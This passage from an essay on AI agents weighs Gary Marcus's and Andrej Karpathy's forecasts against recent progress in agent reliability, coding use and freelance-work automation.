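Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, predicted at the start of 2025 that companies would hype agents all year, but that they would be far from reliable except perhaps in very narrow uses. He was largely right about that year. The developers in METR's study lost time, and the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. The exceptions now include much of programming, large formal proofs, and about two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects, which is too much to call narrow. His point about reliability has held up better, since agents' consistency has improved much more slowly than their average scores.

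Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is more optimistic, but in October 2025 he objected to the slogan "the year of agents" and said it would be the "decade of agents". He wanted an agent that people could employ like an intern, and thought it would take about ten years to fix what was missing, including the ability to keep learning on the job and use a computer well.

His own programming changed much sooner. In January 2026, he wrote that he did about 80% of his coding by hand and with autocomplete in November, and about 80% through agents in December. Other problems on his list remain unsolved. Agents still can't operate a computer reliably, and they depend on files and summaries to remember what they learned in earlier sessions. One year is too short to refute a ten-year forecast, but if the automation rate on freelance work keeps rising at close to its recent pace, ten years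 will prove too long an estimate for that kind of work.
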